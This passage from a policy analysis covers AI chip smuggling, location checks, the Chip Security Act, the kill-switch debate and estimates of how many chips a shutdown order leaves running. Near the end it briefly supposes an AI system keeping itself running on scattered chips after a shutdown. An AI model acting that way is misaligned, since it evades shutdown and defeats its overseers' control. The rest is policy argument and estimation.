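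CSET recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. This would address one of the main weaknesses of the Takata recall, in which carmakers lost track of owners each time a car changed hands. A certified third party would run the servers, because a company that profits from selling chips has a conflict of interest when it checks where they went.

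Nvidia has started with a narrower group, cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips. On 30 November 2026 it announced that these companies would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, describes as free. Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, but even if all 100,000 were powerful recent models, they would account for only about 1% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025.

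The software relies on signed reports that only Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations support, according to Voltgrid News. Epoch AI estimates that Blackwells made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 and apparently none of those smuggled in 2024, so roughly two-thirds of the smuggled chips are too old for this tool. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* notes that developers have demonstrated ping-based checks on H100s. Other software might therefore cover some of the older chips, but a smuggler who already has one would have no reason to install it.

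Location checks strengthen identification, the first link in the four-link chain. American officials cannot inspect or seize a chip once it is in China, so knowing where it is does not neutralise it. The practical benefit is that a missing reply or a wrong location can lead investigators to a smuggling ring before it ships more chips. Feldgoise similarly described the general aim of export enforcement as disrupting large rings to reduce future diversion.

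### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would make such checks compulsory for exports. It is one of three export-control bills that congressional leaders want to attach to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval the leaders needed. As of 4 December, the Act was not yet law and Congress had not released the combined defence bill.

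The most detailed recent wording is in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which a Republican congressman offered for the defence bill in June. It would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. On-site audits, signed statements from a reliable American company and ping-based checks would all qualify. The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, which would be more information than any regulator has had in a car recall.

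Huizenga's text does not direct the department to require anything that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The text also does not direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, or to apply the rules to chips in the United States. The exemption for chips in the United States would leave out about 72% of new computing power if future sales follow the pattern since 2022.

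*The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, CAIS Action Fund, overstates the kill-switch clause by describing it as an explicit ban. The clause limits how officials may interpret the Act, but it does not stop a manufacturer from adding an off-switch voluntarily, and another clause preserves the department's powers under other laws. Congress could also authorise off-switches later.

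The Senate bill went further in one respect, requiring officials to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law regarded as in effect a kill switch. Huizenga's version calls for a study of ways to prevent tampering and unauthorised use. That study could cover off-switches, but the department could not use the Act to require them.

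### The dispute over kill switches

Supporters of off-switches argue that they would work on chips that no inspector can reach. A location check might reveal that 5,000 chips have moved to China, but their new owner could keep using them for years. Chips that needed regular licences would stop working unless the licences were renewed. The approved list for Starlink terminals showed that this approach can work against a determined enemy. Licences could also enforce an international pause in AI development, which location checks could not do alone.

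Critics can reply that nobody has built a working AI chip of this kind, and that the most capable adversaries may be able to make their own chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. An American licence would not have affected those chips, because Huawei would not have built one in. Supporters of off-switches need not claim to stop every chip, however, because slowing an adversary for a few years might outweigh the drawbacks.

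Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* opposes any built-in kill switch, arguing that it would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. The company points out that its processors run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and other systems where a malicious shutdown could kill people. It compares the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device introduced by the US government in 1993 that gave officials a way to read encrypted messages. The government abandoned it after researchers found basic flaws.

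The attack on KA-SAT supports Nvidia's argument. Petrie's design has no "off" command for an attacker to send, but an attacker could still stop chips from working by shutting down the licensing service. The medical examples are less relevant to a rule limited to data-centre chips, although hospitals also use data centres.

Nvidia also has a commercial reason to oppose controls, since manufacturers earn money from every chip they sell, wherever it ends up, as CAIS Action Fund notes. The security argument could still be right, but Nvidia's commercial interest is a good reason to look for support for it from people who do not sell chips.

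Some groups want location checks but no off-switch. Their strongest argument is that the government can get much of the benefit without creating anything that could shut down a hospital or a bank. CAIS Action Fund argues that a software update could add the checks through channels that data centres already use, and that the software could neither read a customer's data nor slow a chip down. Better tracking might also let the United States sell more chips to friendly countries, because it would not have to restrict a whole region to stop a few smugglers. The Heritage Foundation likes that companies could choose their own method.

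Opponents of tracking doubt that it would work or be safe. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because chips sit inside servers whose ownership and use are often unclear. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law fears that hackers could steal location data on sensitive American sites or exploit a flaw in the tracking software to disable chips. Hackers might be able to disable chips even if the software has no shutdown function, because a flaw may give them powers that the designers never intended.

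The claim that tracking is impossible has become hard to defend. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed mandates "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the Act, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But the company now plans to require location reports from some customers.

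Supporters are less convincing on privacy. CAIS Action Fund says location data would stay with companies unless they found a problem, but Huizenga's version of the bill would let the Commerce Department verify locations itself and keep its own record of users.

Foreign buyers have the most to lose from an American off-switch. A country that ran its hospitals, banks and government offices on licensed chips would need Washington's approval every few days or weeks. A trade dispute could then threaten its whole economy. Ukraine's drones lost Starlink service in October 2026 during a political dispute with Washington. A cautious buyer might prefer slower Chinese chips, or build its own.

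Those who have made this case in public seem to be mostly American companies and research institutes, not the buyers. Beijing has denounced the measures in the defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). But China is the target of the controls and has its own chips to sell, so it does not speak for an American ally that wants to buy Nvidia's products.

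Supporters of off-switches could offer such buyers a share of the control. If licences needed signatures from six of nine governments, the United States could not cut off a customer on its own. But it might not accept that arrangement, because it would also be unable to disable smuggled chips on its own. Location checks would be easier for buyers to accept, since the checks cannot stop a chip from working, but some governments may still object to telling a foreign power where their computers are.

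### How soon a new design would cover the stock

A rule that applied only to newly made chips would leave every older chip unlocked. But the new chips would soon exceed the older ones in total computing power, because the computing power sold each quarter doubles about every nine months (Josh You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*).

When sales grow at a steady rate, the total ever sold eventually doubles at the same rate. The total nine months ago was therefore half of today's, and everything sold since makes up the other half. If every new chip complied from the day a rule took effect, the share of all computing power ever sold that it covered after *t* months would be:

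1 − 2^(−t/9)

| Time since the rule took effect | Computing power covered |
|---|---|
| 9 months | 50% |
| 1 year | 60% |
| 2 years | 84% |
| 30 months | 90% |
| 3 years | 94% |
| 5 years | 99% |

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. The latest year's additions therefore made up about 62% of the total, close to the 60% in the table.

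The table measures computing power. The share of individual chips covered would be lower, because newer chips are more powerful. The calculation also assumes that sales keep doubling every nine months, which shortages of electricity or money could prevent. If sales doubled only every 18 months, each step in the table would take about twice as long.

Coverage starts to grow only when locked chips go on sale. If they took 18 months to develop, 90% coverage would be about four years away, and the unlocked stock would have grown fourfold before the first locked chip appeared. Each nine months of delay doubles the computing power that a later rule would not cover.

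Old chips also stay useful for a long time. IFP, an American think tank, finds that earlier generations were used to train leading models for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Smugglers would probably keep unlocked chips even longer, and those chips would probably rise in price once new ones had locks.

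### A million chips in three groups

A worked example shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose that governments order operators to switch off a million AI chips and keep them off. None of the chips has a built-in off-switch. All the figures below are assumptions:

- Cooperative operators hold 900,000 chips. They switch off 99.5% within a week and 99.9% within 90 days, but never find the rest in their inventories.
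- Reluctant operators hold 70,000. They are known companies that dispute the order, and the number still running halves every 30 days until only 5% remain.
- Hidden holders have the other 30,000, or 3%, the same as the smuggled share of the world's computing power. Investigators disable none in the first week, 5% within 90 days and 20% within a year.

| Group | Chips at the start | Running after a week | After 90 days | After a year |
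|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 900,000 | 4,500 | 900 | 900 |
| Reluctant | 70,000 | 59,500 | 8,750 | 3,500 |
| Hidden | 30,000 | 30,000 | 28,500 | 24,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 94,000 | 38,150 | 28,400 |
| Share neutralised | – | 90.6% | 96.2% | 97.2% |

The campaign neutralises more than 90% of the chips in a week, faster than any recall, and then almost stops. At first, reluctant operators hold most of the remaining chips, so legal pressure and compensation would help most in the early months. After a year, 85% of the remaining chips are hidden. To reduce the remainder to 1%, or 10,000 chips, investigators would have to disable about 81% of the hidden chips instead of 20%.

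The assumption about cooperative operators matters too. Microsoft updated only 97% of its own Windows devices in about six months. Switching a chip off is simpler than updating it, but if cooperative operators also missed 3%, they would leave 27,000 chips running, almost as many as the smugglers held.

Off-switches would reduce the number of hidden chips that keep working, but only if new chips had been sold with them for long enough before the order. Suppose they had been for one year, so that 60% of the hidden chips had an off-switch, and holders could defeat 5% of the switches. About 12,900 hidden chips would keep working after the licences ran out. With two years of such sales, the number would be about 6,100. Both figures are optimistic because they treat shares of computing power as shares of chips and assume that smugglers do not favour older models.

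### When 10,000 chips are enough to matter

Ten thousand H100s are a small cluster by current standards. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre had a capacity of 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 300,000 by June 2025. The record has doubled about every seven months. If that pace continued, it would reach around 1.8 million by December 2026, and 10,000 H100s would be about half a per cent of that.

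A group with that many chips could not keep up with the leading developers in training new models. Training that takes one month on 100,000 chips would take at least ten months on 10,000. Newer chips would shorten that time. Megaspeed's missing processors, mostly Blackwells, average about 2.2 H100-equivalents each, so 10,000 of them would do the work of about 22,000 H100s.

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. A thief who had stolen a powerful model, or an AI system trying to keep itself running, might need fewer than 10,000 chips, and those could be scattered across many sites. A 99% completion rate that left 10,000 chips working would therefore be a failure.

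The remainder also has to stay small. By Epoch AI's central estimate, smugglers brought about 280,000 chips into China in 2025. At that rate, they could replace 10,000 disabled chips in about 13 days.
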